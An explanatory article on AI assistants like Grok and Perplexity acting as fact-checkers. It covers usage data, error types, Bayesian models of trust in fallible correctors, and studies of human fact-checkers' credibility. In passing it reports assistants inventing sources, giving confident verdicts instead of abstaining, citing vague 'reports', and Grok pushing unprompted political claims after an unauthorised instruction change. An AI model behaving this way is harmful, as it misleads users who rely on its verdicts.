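# AI assistants as correctors of misinformation, and how their own errors weaken that role

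## How AI assistants came to correct false claims

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, is a program built on a large language model that answers questions in ordinary language. People use these programs to write code and plan holidays, and also to check whether something they have read is true. When an assistant explains why a claim is false, it does work that used to fall mostly to journalists and professional fact-checkers. Its answers are generally informative, but some are wrong. A wrong answer misleads the person who asked and may make them slower to believe later answers, even correct ones.

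### The terms, with one example

Suppose members of a neighbourhood group share a message that city buses will be free from Monday for anyone over 60. Ana, who is 63, asks an assistant whether this is true.

The reply contains a *verdict*, a judgement that the claim is true, false, mixed or undecided. If the assistant tells her that the claim is false or misleading, usually with reasons, she has received a *correction*. Whether the verdict is right depends on what the bus company has actually decided:

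| | Verdict: "true" | Verdict: "false" |
|---|---|---|
| **The buses really are free** | accurate confirmation | *false alarm* |
| **The message is a hoax** | *miss* | accurate correction |

A false alarm makes Ana pay fares she didn't need to pay, while a miss may get her fined. The two errors also affect her beliefs differently. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, call believing something inaccurate "incorrect acceptance" and doubting something accurate "incorrect rejection". A miss leaves Ana believing the hoax, while a false alarm persuades her to doubt something true.

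A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by an AI model that is false or has no support in its sources, such as a quotation from a press release that the bus company never issued. The assistant's verdict can still be correct. The buses may well cost money, as it said, even though it made up the press release. *Source credibility* is how believable the assistant seems to Ana. It combines perceived expertise (whether the assistant seems to know about bus fares) and perceived trustworthiness (whether it seems honest). Both are impressions, and either can be far from the assistant's real accuracy.

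### Who issued corrections before

For most of the last decade, the people who systematically corrected false claims were professional fact-checkers, usually journalists, who pick a public claim, investigate it and publish a verdict. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that checked posts on Facebook and Instagram, described the process. Meta, which owns both platforms, identified material for review. Fact-checkers chose claims by their own editorial standards, investigated them using primary sources, interviews and public data, and rated them. Meta then showed posts rated false or misleading to fewer people and notified users who had shared them.

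On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this eight-year partnership, starting in the United States, and replace it with notes written by users (Associated Press, 2025, *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes*). Part of the public case against the human fact-checkers was that they made mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the system had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). He also cited the political environment after Donald Trump's election victory (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*).

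The replacement was modeled on Community Notes, which already ran on X, formerly Twitter. Any enrolled user can write a note on a post and classify the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. Other contributors rate the note, and X displays it only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 69,157 posts from spring 2025 that users had asked Grok about. Contributors had written notes on only 4.9% of these posts, and only 18.8% of the notes were rated helpful enough to be displayed. The median time from a post to its first displayed note was 21 hours.

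X also never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate. Wack and Warren found 2,981 such notes on posts that users had questioned in January and February 2026. Professional fact-checkers also confirm few claims, because they choose what to check. In a dataset covering 39 organisations, "true" made up 8% of verdicts. An assistant checks whatever users send. When Grok gave a plain true or false verdict on the questioned posts, it answered "true" 51.4% of the time. That figure depends on Grok's own judgement, but a check against a model from the AI search company Perplexity put the share at 50.2% in a sample of 600 queries. If the figure is roughly right, calling a true claim false is a bigger concern for assistants than for fact-checkers, who mostly investigate falsehoods and so have few chances to make that error.

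### "@grok is this true"

The German broadcaster DW reports that Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and that X opened it to non-paying users in December 2024. The most important change for corrections came on 7 March 2025, when X let users tag Grok in a conversation. Anyone who doubts a post can ask Grok about it in a reply, and Grok answers in the thread. Over the next six months, "@grok is this true" became the most common message to the bot, with 447,083 such posts, according to the news site Indicator, which took the count from an early draft by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand.

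That research has gone through several versions, and its totals have changed. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, February 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two. According to Wack and Warren, a September 2026 version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, gives 1,555,275 for the same months. That is more than 6,000 requests a day. Most requests concern politics, economics and current events. People who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity.

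Some people tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post, not to get an answer. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort their 47,899 queries, and it classed about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question. Bobek and colleagues sorted 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages and classed 17.8% as verification, compared with Wack and Warren's 7.6%. The two teams chose their samples and categories differently, so the gap doesn't indicate a trend. Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of users in their sample of Grok's replies had called on it just once. Some of those users will have asked again outside the sample, but it's probably true that many people try the bot and few rely on it.

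Questions asked in private chats leave no public trace, so the only evidence of how common they are comes from surveys, which are a less direct measure. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10% worldwide. A third of those users, or about 3% of everyone surveyed, ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. Asking about facts in general is more common. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), which covers six countries, reports that 18% of respondents had used AI to answer factual questions in the previous week. Neither the 3% nor the 18% isolates people who, like Ana, want to check a particular claim, because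 the first concerns the reliability of news outlets and the second includes many ordinary look-ups. Some people also receive a verdict without going to an assistant, since 57% of Simon's respondents had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine that week.

### How an assistant produces a correction

Before it can check a claim, the assistant has to work out what the claim means, including which city the message refers to, whether "free" means all day or only outside the rush hour, and whether the author is joking. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of AI-written notes on X, prints the instructions for one such system. They tell the model to find the post, identify its author, look for signs of a parody account, and read the top comments to see whether other people take the post as a joke. At this step, the assistant can err by checking a claim that nobody made or by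 mistaking what a picture shows. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put questions to several chatbots, some answered that a fake council poster was official and that footage came from Iran or Israel when it did not.

Next the assistant needs evidence, which it can recall or look up. When it recalls, it composes an answer from patterns in its training text, which may be out of date. A model whose training ended in spring has no information about fares that changed in autumn. Search helps only if somebody has already published something reliable, and in the first hours of an event often nobody has. Cameron Martel, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser (2026) in an interview for *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that breaking news is the main limit of AI fact-checking, but that AI can be very helpful with long-debunked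 myths. When information is ambiguous or insufficient, models are also prone to hallucination, making up a confident answer, as a researcher explains in Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*. The alternative is *abstention*, saying that one does not know. Under the note-writing instructions, the model should return an empty result if it cannot find enough evidence. Grok seldom abstains; it declined to give a verdict on 2.1% of the posts in Wack and Warren's data.

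Once a search returns results, the assistant must weigh them. Twenty neighbourhood pages may repeat the message about free buses while only the company's fare table contradicts it. An assistant that treats repetition as confirmation will get the answer wrong. Something like this seems to have happened in June 2025, when a false story spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked 11 chatbots about it six days after the first such claim appeared, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also confirmed it, and Perplexity's cited "multiple credible reports".

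The assistant then gives a verdict, and errors from earlier steps can lead it to call a true claim false or miss a false one. It can also make new errors at this step, by forcing a half-true claim into "true" or "false" (the buses are free, but only after nine) or by answering the same question differently for two people. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed roughly 130,000 posts and found both inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. The operator can also bias the verdict. After Grok began posting unprompted about "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification, AFP reported, and Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, warned that assistants can give biased answers after people change their instructions. It is hard to measure how often verdicts are wrong overall, partly because professional fact-checkers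 often disagree about the same posts.

Last, the assistant explains itself, and the typical fault is an explanation that the reader cannot check. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Ana can check a link to the fare table but not a phrase like "reports indicate". Even a good link helps only readers who open it. According to the Reuters Institute, 9% of people across 27 countries use chatbots for news, and 4% say they always or often click through to the original source, which is a little under half of those users.

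### Private chat, public reply, attached note

Who can catch a mistake in a correction depends on where the correction appears. If Ana asks in a private chat, only she sees the answer, so nobody else can object to it. She learns of an error only from a source outside the chat, such as a ticket inspector.

If she tags Grok under the original post, the author, her neighbours and any passing expert can read the reply and dispute it, but in practice few do. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies, so most public replies get little more scrutiny than a private chat. The median doesn't show how much attention the few replies under viral posts get. The great advantage of public replies is speed, with the typical answer in early 2026 arriving 59 seconds after the question. But the question tends to come late. In 2025 the median request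 for verification came about six hours after the post, by which time many people had presumably read it uncorrected.

A note attached to a post reaches everyone who sees the post from then on, and it appears only after people who tend to disagree have voted for it. But only 3.3% of the posts that users questioned in Wack and Warren's sample carried a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. X has allowed automated note-writers since September 2025, and by January 2026 they had written about 18% of the notes rated helpful, by Indicator's count. Human raters decide whether these AI-drafted notes are displayed.

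Grok's quick replies may be reducing activity in the slower Community Notes programme. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the earlier trend in Community Notes forward and found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below it in the three months after Grok's arrival. Comparison with a projected trend is weak evidence that Grok caused the shortfall. Bobek and colleagues found that the number of Grok requests on a post did not predict whether a helpful note followed. Both results can hold if volunteers are contributing less across the whole programme, rather than specifically on the posts Grok has answered.

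Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes, Haner reports. Yet in the nine countries that Simon and his colleagues surveyed, 75% of those who use AI for factual questions trust the answers. Only 21% of respondents say they use AI because it is more reliable than other sources, while 64% cite convenience. Many people therefore take corrections from a source that they have good reason to think fallible. This raises the questions of whether a source that makes mistakes can still correct others, and how much harm its mistakes do, both by distorting people's beliefs and by making them less likely to believe it later when it is right.

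## How much a correction from a fallible source should change a belief

Suppose Ana is 70% sure that the buses will be free, and the assistant tells her that the claim is false. If the assistant never made mistakes, she should drop the belief, and if it answered at random, she should ignore it. If its reliability is somewhere in between, she can work out how much to change her belief with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative and don't describe any actual assistant.

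### From a verdict to a belief

Ana needs three quantities: p, her belief before the verdict that the claim is true; the hit rate h, the share of false claims that the assistant calls false; and the false-alarm rate f, the share of true claims that it calls false. After a "false" verdict, the probability that the claim is true is

p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × h)

Suppose Ana finds 1,000 claims as believable as this one, and 700 are true and 300 are false. A strong assistant, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.05, calls 270 of the false claims and 35 of the true ones false. About 11% of its 305 "false" verdicts are therefore mistaken, so such a verdict should lower Ana's confidence in the claim from 70% to about 11%. A weak assistant, with h = 0.7 and f = 0.3, calls 210 of the false claims and 210 of the true ones false, so its verdict should lower her confidence only to 50%.

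A "false" verdict multiplies the odds that the claim is false by the likelihood ratio, h/f, which is 18 for the strong assistant and 2.3 for the weak one. If an assistant is as likely to reject a true claim as a false one, the ratio is 1 and its verdict should not change the reader's belief, however confident the wording.

A single accuracy figure doesn't determine this ratio. Two assistants could each be right about 90% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, even if one rarely misses a falsehood (h = 0.99, f = 0.19) and the other rarely raises a false alarm (h = 0.81, f = 0.01). A "false" verdict should lower Ana's belief to 31% if it comes from the first assistant and to 3% if it comes from the second.

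The false-alarm rate matters so much because f is the denominator and can be very small. If the strong assistant caught every false claim, raising h from 0.9 to 1, Ana's belief would end at 10% instead of 11%. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.05 to 0.10, her belief would end at 21%.

How often a "false" verdict is wrong also depends on the share of checked claims that are true. If 8% of the claims that reach the strong assistant are true, which matches the share of fact-checkers' verdicts that were "true", about one in 200 of its "false" verdicts will be wrong. If half are true, which is roughly the share Grok judged true among posts that users doubted, one in 19 will be wrong.

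### Why some of the false belief may rationally remain

Ana's 70% came partly from the neighbour's message. Suppose she had put the chance of free buses at 30% before reading it. The strong assistant's correction takes her well below 30%, but the weak assistant's leaves her at 50%, so the message still influences her somewhat. Psychologists call this pattern the continued influence effect and have usually treated it as a bias. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, argue that it can be rational, because the person has heard two contradictory reports and isn't certain how reliable either source is.

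*Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, an earlier conference paper by the same team (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019), describes the test. The researchers gave 101 people short news stories in which a source, such as a police officer, made a statement about the cause of an event, and the same source or another later contradicted it. They asked participants how likely a reliable or unreliable source would be to make each statement, and entered the answers into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that Bayes' rule updates together. In the network, belief in the original statement stayed above its starting level after the contradiction, and the estimated reliability of the sources fell instead. This happened because whoever makes the later report already knows about the earlier one, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

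Participants lowered their reliability ratings. Their answers to comprehension questions also showed the usual continued influence, but when asked directly for a probability, they gave up more of the original belief than the network did. Desai and colleagues add that very few people could carry out the full calculation. Bayes' rule is therefore better used as a standard for people's responses than as an account of how they think. By that standard, an experimenter who finds that some false belief remains after a correction can't call it irrational without knowing how reliable the person thought each source was.

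### A running tally

So far Ana has known the assistant's error rates, but in practice she has to estimate them. The simplest way is to count how many of its verdicts turned out right and wrong. With nine right and one wrong, she estimates its accuracy at 0.90. One more error lowers the estimate to 9/11, or 0.82, and she would need nine more correct verdicts, for 18 out of 20, to return to 0.90. Even at 0.82, the assistant is more accurate than a neighbour who is right 70% of the time, so the error gives her no reason to ask the neighbour instead.

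If a user has counted 90 correct verdicts and 10 wrong ones from an assistant, one more error lowers her estimate of its accuracy by only about one percentage point. The assistant must then give nine correct verdicts to return the estimate to 90%, because a 90% record has nine correct verdicts for every error. With a longer record at the same accuracy, the drop would be smaller, but recovery would still take nine correct verdicts.

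Ana's tally can start before she has used the assistant at all. In the usual mathematical version, which *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) sets out, a person's initial opinion takes the form of expected past successes and failures. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, applies the idea to people who receive an AI's verdicts on claims. If someone has heard that the assistant's accuracy is ρ, and gives that statement the weight of κ verdicts, then after seeing n verdicts, m of them right, their estimate is

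(κ × ρ + m) / (κ + n)

With ρ = 0.9 and κ = 10, a new user is in the same position as Ana after nine right answers and one wrong one. If the first answer the new user gets is wrong, the estimate falls to 0.82. For someone who gives the advertised figure the weight of 100 verdicts, it would fall only to 0.89.

The tally gives successes and failures equal weight, but people may not. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) fitted a weighted version to 39 people who worked with four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, a failure counted for more than a success. If a failure counts three times as much, trust in a source that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. The tally didn't fit four participants, who reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did.

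Ana would do even better to keep two tallies, one for claims that proved true and one for claims that proved false, because she needs f and h separately. Few people are likely to keep such records.

### Errors that nobody notices

A tally can only include verdicts whose outcome Ana learns, and she may learn of errors more or less often than she learns of successes. Let a be the assistant's true accuracy, s the rate at which she finds out that a correct verdict was correct, and e the rate at which she finds out that a wrong one was wrong. Among the verdicts whose outcome she knows, the share that were correct is

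a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × e)

Suppose the assistant gives her 1,000 verdicts, 900 of them right, and she sees one in ten of the correct verdicts confirmed. If she discovers half of the 100 errors, she has seen 90 successes and 50 failures, and the assistant looks 64% accurate. If she discovers only one error in 20, she has seen just five failures, and it looks 95% accurate. The table also shows how each impression would change her 70% belief after a "false" verdict, assuming she thinks the assistant is equally accurate on true and false claims.

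| Share of errors she notices | Accuracy as she sees it | Her belief after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 56% |
| 10%, the same as for correct verdicts | 0.90 | 21% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 11% |

The right answer for an assistant that is 90% accurate on both kinds of claim is 21%. One user can therefore trust the same assistant far too little and another too much, although both have counted correctly. More experience doesn't solve the problem, because the tally settles on the wrong number and each new observation moves it less as it grows.

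Whether people discover an error depends on what they do after the verdict. A ticket inspector will expose a miss, but after a false alarm Ana buys a ticket and may never learn that the assistant was wrong. In cases like this, false alarms go unnoticed more often than misses, so she will underestimate the false-alarm rate f, which matters most when the assistant calls something false.

Trust may also affect how many errors people find. Trattner assumes that people check less when an assistant seems more reliable. In his simulations, which contain no human data, simulated users checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, and 57% when it made errors and they had been warned that it would. If real users behave this way, overtrust tends to persist because the people who most need to discover errors check the least. *Verification Without Distrust* raises the possibility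 that people check a chatbot's answers out of routine, regardless of trust, which would weaken this effect.

The visibility formula has the same form as the long-run result of Guo and Yang's weighted tally, with noticing rates in place of weights. People could therefore distrust an accurate assistant because they notice its errors more often than its successes, or because they notice both equally but give errors more weight. An experiment can separate these explanations by telling participants whether each verdict was right. Any remaining gap between trust and accuracy must then come from the weights or from participants' initial beliefs.

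### Judging a source by whether it agrees

Ana often never finds out who was right. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, distinguish two ways of estimating a source's reliability. One is based on known outcomes, like the tally. The other is based on expectation, where a person judges the source by how well its claims fit what they already believe.

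*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares a simple model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2003 with a later one by Erik Olsson. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser whose reports are unrelated to the truth. Suppose Ana gives each possibility a 50% chance, and a randomiser would say "false" half the time. When the assistant says that the buses aren't free, her belief that they are should fall from 70% to 44%. Her belief that the assistant is reliable should also fall, from 50% to 38%, because a reliable source was less likely than a randomiser to contradict something she thought probable. If the assistant had said "true", her trust in it would have risen to 58%, so an assistant can gain credibility by confirming a hoax to people who already believe it.

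*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people rated a source more highly when it made claims they expected. *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2025) describes a study in which 200 American Democrats and Republicans read that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe. The prosecutor's rated reliability fell by about 18 points out of 100 when the politician belonged to the participant's own party, and by about 10 when he belonged to the other. The researchers point out that some extra doubt about the accuser was reasonable, even though it looks like partisan bias, because participants had thought a bribe unlikely when the politician was from their own party.

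Revising trust in a source according to whether it agrees with one's own beliefs is a poor substitute for finding out who was right. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that revised their trust this way over ten reports from one source. When these agents had no background knowledge about the claim, their beliefs ended up hardly more accurate than those of agents whose trust stayed fixed at about two-thirds. They also couldn't recognise a consistent liar, because they had begun by trusting the source.

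Bovens and Hartmann's model is also too severe for a source that is usually right. In the model, a reliable source never errs, so two contradictory answers to the same question prove that the source is a randomiser, and the listener should return to her earlier belief. But AI assistants sometimes contradict themselves, and their answers still carry information. Olsson's model avoids this problem by allowing every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong.

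### Topics, motives and updates

Even a well-kept tally can mislead if errors cluster by topic. Suppose an assistant is 99% accurate on old myths and 60% accurate on breaking news, and nine in ten of Ana's questions concern myths. Her tally will approach 95%. If she applies that figure to a "false" verdict on breaking news, her belief in the claim will fall from 70% to 11%, when it should fall only to 61%. Separate tallies for each topic would fix this, but each would include fewer answers, so a single error would change it a lot.

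Assistants can also share errors. If two weak assistants independently judge the claim false, Ana's confidence in it should fall from 70% to 30%. If the second only found the same mistaken web page as the first, her confidence should stay at 50%, where it was after the first verdict.

Suspicion of motive raises a different problem, because a biased source errs in a predictable direction. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, give the example of a politician who keeps defending his party's failed policies. A listener who treats him as merely unreliable would expect him to criticise a successful policy, but he will praise that too. In their model, what a biased source says depends on which side the claim helps, so a statement against the source's own side is stronger evidence. In terms of Bayes' rule, h and f differ from claim to claim. Suppose an assistant's maker favours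 one party. Among claims that hurt the party, the assistant calls 90% of the false ones false, but also 60% of the true ones. A "false" verdict on such a claim should lower Ana's belief in it only from 70% to 61%. If, among claims that help the party, it calls 40% of the false ones false and only 2% of the true ones, a "false" verdict should lower her belief from 70% to 10%.

Listeners may disagree about a corrector's motive. Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*, modelled observers who see an authority debunk a claim and infer whether the claim is false and whether the authority cares about accuracy or wants to harm one side. They simulated 243 pairs of groups. In each pair, one group began 80% sure of a set of claims and the other 20% sure, but both began with the same opinion of the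 authority. After five debunkings, the groups had converged in only a minority of simulations. In some of the others, they had also come to disagree about the authority's honesty, which could divide them on a new topic where they had begun with identical views. The median gap on the new topic was about 8 percentage points. The study had no human participants, so it shows that careful reasoning can produce such a split but doesn't measure how often this happens.

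Finally, keeping a tally means assuming that the source stays the same, a limitation that Guo and Yang acknowledge in their own model. Companies replace the model behind an assistant or change its instructions, often without the user noticing. Suppose Ana has recorded 90 right and 10 wrong when a new version arrives that is 98% accurate. After 50 more verdicts, 49 of them right, her full tally gives 0.93. If she had shrunk the old record to nine right and one wrong at the changeover, her estimate would be 0.97, much closer to the true 0.98. But a smaller record also makes her estimate more sensitive to each new verdict. If the new version's first answer is wrong, her estimate falls to 0.82 instead of 0.89, and she can't yet tell whether the new version made a rare mistake or is less accurate than the old one.

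## What the credibility of human fact-checkers does to their corrections

Under Bayes' rule, a correction should change a belief more when the listener thinks its source is reliable. Researchers have tested whether people respond this way to human correctors, including journalists, officials and professional fact-checkers. The results suggest how people might respond to AI assistants, but assistants differ from journalists in ways that could make the results a poor guide.

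### Trustworthiness and expertise

Guillory and Geraci (2013) gave people a report that someone had seen a politician accept a bribe, followed by a correction from a source of high or low credibility. When the more credible source made the correction, participants referred to the bribe less often in their later answers. Two further experiments varied either the source's expertise or its trustworthiness and kept the other at a moderate level. A more trustworthy source made the correction more effective, but a more expert one did not.

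Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, reported an average partial eta squared of 0.145 across the two experiments that found an effect. This means the source accounted for about 14.5% of the variation in answers that no other factor in the experiment explained, which psychologists usually count as a large effect. They also noted a flaw in the test of expertise. The "expert" in the bribery story was the politician himself or his campaign manager, and the "non-expert" was his rival's wife. The politician and his manager were closer to the events, but that isn't what people usually mean by expertise, and all three had reasons to lie.

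Ecker and Antonio ran their own test with 53 students and six news stories. In one story, fish died in a river and early reports blamed pollution from a mining company. A man named Todd Hunter then said that the mine had caused no contamination. In a pilot study, people had rated the expertise and trustworthiness of possible identities for Hunter, such as a biologist at the water department or an employee of the mine. The researchers used these ratings to choose sources who scored high or low on each trait.

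The students then answered questions such as whether the mining company should pay a fine, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 10 on how much they relied on the original claim. The average score was 5.31 without a correction, 4.35 after a correction from a trustworthy source, and 5.12 after one from an untrustworthy source. That last score was not statistically distinguishable from the score without a correction. Trustworthiness had a partial eta squared of 0.14. Expertise had no detectable effect, even though the students thought the sources differed at least as much in expertise as in trustworthiness. But with only 53 students, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

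A follow-up in which 68 students rated each message's credibility as they read it did not replicate the result. Neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy correctors reduced the students' reliance on the original claim. Ecker and Antonio suspect that the constant rating made students sceptical of the corrections, but they call this speculative. *Vaccination against misinformation* also reports that trustworthy correctors did no better than expert ones, perhaps because participants paid little attention to who was speaking. A 2020 meta-analysis that Ecker and Antonio cite found that the corrector's credibility made no significant difference to how much of the false belief remained. The evidence that trustworthiness matters more than expertise therefore comes from a few small experiments, and other experiments contradict it.

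The stories may also have made trustworthiness matter more. In an earlier study, Guillory and Geraci asked participants why they thought someone was issuing the correction. Most thought it fixed a mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up, and these people relied more on the original claim. When a mine employee says the mine is clean, the obvious worry is that he is lying. A reader of a fact-check about crime statistics has less reason to suspect a cover-up and more reason to wonder whether the writer understood the figures, so expertise could matter more there.

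There is some evidence that the credibility of fact-checkers affects how well their corrections work, though this evidence is hard to interpret. Ecker and Antonio mention two studies in which corrections from health agencies worked better than corrections from individuals. But in one of them, corrections from the news agency Reuters worked as well as those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so medical expertise was probably not the main reason.

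Glauser describes a 2025 study by Martel and colleagues in which both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople. However, participants could find a lay jury at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large and politically balanced and its members had consulted each other. The study looked at how legitimate the panels seemed, which may not predict whether people believe their verdicts.

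### Readers who distrust fact-checkers

Many people doubt that fact-checkers are impartial. *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper on the system that became Community Notes, cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side. American conservatives are more likely to see misinformation and less likely to trust fact-checking, so if distrust made corrections useless, fact-checkers would have little effect on the people who see misinformation most often.

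*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged a mix of true and false news posts. Some participants saw fact-checkers' warning labels on most of the false posts, and others saw none.

| | Fall in belief in false posts | Fall in sharing of false posts |
|---|---|---|
| **All participants** | 27.6% | 24.7% |
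| **Those who most distrusted fact-checkers** | 12.9% | 16.7% |

Among the most distrustful participants, the effect on belief was a little under half the average, and the effect on sharing was about two-thirds of the average. Bayes' rule can explain why any effect remained. Suppose one of Ana's neighbours is 70% sure that the buses will be free, and thinks that fact-checkers are right only 60% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. A "false" verdict should still lower his belief to 61%.

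MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) gives the researchers' other possible explanations. A label may prompt people to think harder about the headline, whoever issued it. People may also avoid sharing a labelled post because it could harm their reputation, which would fit with labels losing less of their effect on sharing. And some politically engaged Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers because politicians have taught them to, without deeply believing it. Distrust doesn't seem to come from ignorance, since Republicans who knew more about how news is produced, or who did better on a reasoning test, trusted fact-checkers even less than other Republicans did.

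In these experiments, the labels appeared only on false posts, so participants never saw a true post labeled by mistake. The results therefore show how distrustful people respond to an accurate fact-checker. Those people might respond differently to one that sometimes rejects true stories.

Readers may also know which way a fact-checker leans. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 216 American liberals and conservatives to see warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker", warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker" or no warnings. They told the Blue group that its fact-checker leaned liberal and often called conservative politicians' statements false, and told the Red group the reverse. Participants then rated the accuracy of 12 political headlines, six of them false, from 1 to 7.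 For the two warning groups, each false headline carried the fact-checker's warning and a short correction, which had the same text for both groups. The table shows the average ratings of the false headlines.

| | No fact-checker | Fact-checker from the reader's side | Fact-checker from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Headline favours the reader's side** | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| **Headline favours the other side** | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

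When a false headline favoured the reader's own side, both fact-checkers lowered belief in it by about 1.5 points, with no significant difference between them. When a headline favoured the other side, readers already doubted it, and only a fact-checker from that side lowered belief significantly. Young and de-Wit's model would predict this, because a liberal fact-checker who rejects a pro-liberal story is speaking against their own side. But Lee and colleagues found this advantage only among conservatives, in groups of 38 or fewer. The experiment also had no neutral fact-checker, so it can't show how much less persuasive the fact-checkers were because they were partisan.

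### The trust cost of an accurate correction

Fact-checkers can also lose trust by calling a claim false, even when they are right. In *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (Nieman Lab, 2024), Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn describe two studies of how people judge the author of a fact-check. About 10% of participants strongly distrusted a journalist who had confirmed a claim, compared with about 22% for a journalist who had corrected one.

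*People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* (Dolan, 2024) describes two studies that found more distrust of journalists who corrected claims, among liberals and conservatives alike. In the first study, 691 people rated the likelihood of eight political or economic claims and then read a real fact-check of one of them. The second used articles about marketing claims, such as whether a cooking trick saved time, and did not call the articles fact-checks. Participants found corrections more surprising, wanted more evidence for them, and were more likely to suspect the journalist of pushing an agenda or seeking attention. They distrusted the journalist more even when the correction had changed their minds.

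Some of this distrust may be reasonable. Participants had mostly found the claims plausible, and in Bovens and Hartmann's model people should think less of a source that contradicts something they consider probable. But Stein told Dolan that the effect also appeared for claims that participants suspected were false. In those cases a correction should have improved their opinion of the journalist, so disagreement can't fully explain the distrust. Since the fact-checks were real, the confirmed and corrected claims must have been different, and some of the gap may come from the claims themselves. The second study found the same pattern with very different claims, which is somewhat reassuring.

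Li, Foley and colleagues compared a conventional news story containing corrective information with one in the format of a fact-check. Readers of the fact-check judged the facts more accurately but were also more likely to think the journalist and the story were biased. In a four-country experiment that Wack and Warren cite, people were more willing to engage with fact-checks framed as confirmations than with ones framed as refutations.

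A fact-check can lower trust in news media generally, as well as in the fact-checker. Bachmann and Valenzuela (2023), in *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking*, ran two preregistered experiments in Chile with 1,472 participants in total. They varied the images in political fact-checks and how transparent the fact-checks were. All versions reduced false beliefs by similar amounts. But compared with control groups, people who read the fact-checks trusted news less and saw the media as more biased. The effect was larger when the fact-check debunked a false claim that suited the reader's own politics.

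Fact-checking can also raise trust. *Beyond Belief Correction* cites a 2018 study by Pingree and colleagues in which it increased trust in the media under certain circumstances. It is unclear how much a loss of trust affects later corrections. Stein and Meyersohn asked how much people trusted a journalist they had just read, and the Chilean experiments asked about trust in news in general. To find out whether a journalist who has debunked one claim is less persuasive about the next, researchers would have to give the same readers another correction from the same journalist.

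### After a fact-checker's mistake

Very few experiments show people a fact-checker's mistake and then measure the effect of its next correction. The closest evidence comes from *The continued influence effect and situation models*, in which Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) described correctors with good or bad records. They had 435 people in the UK read a story about dead fish near a waterworks. One reporter said that a pharmaceutical company had illegally dumped chemicals in the river, and another later said that there was no evidence of this. Each reporter was presented either as a credible journalist who had shared truthful information in the past or as a less credible blogger who had shared something incorrect or misleading.

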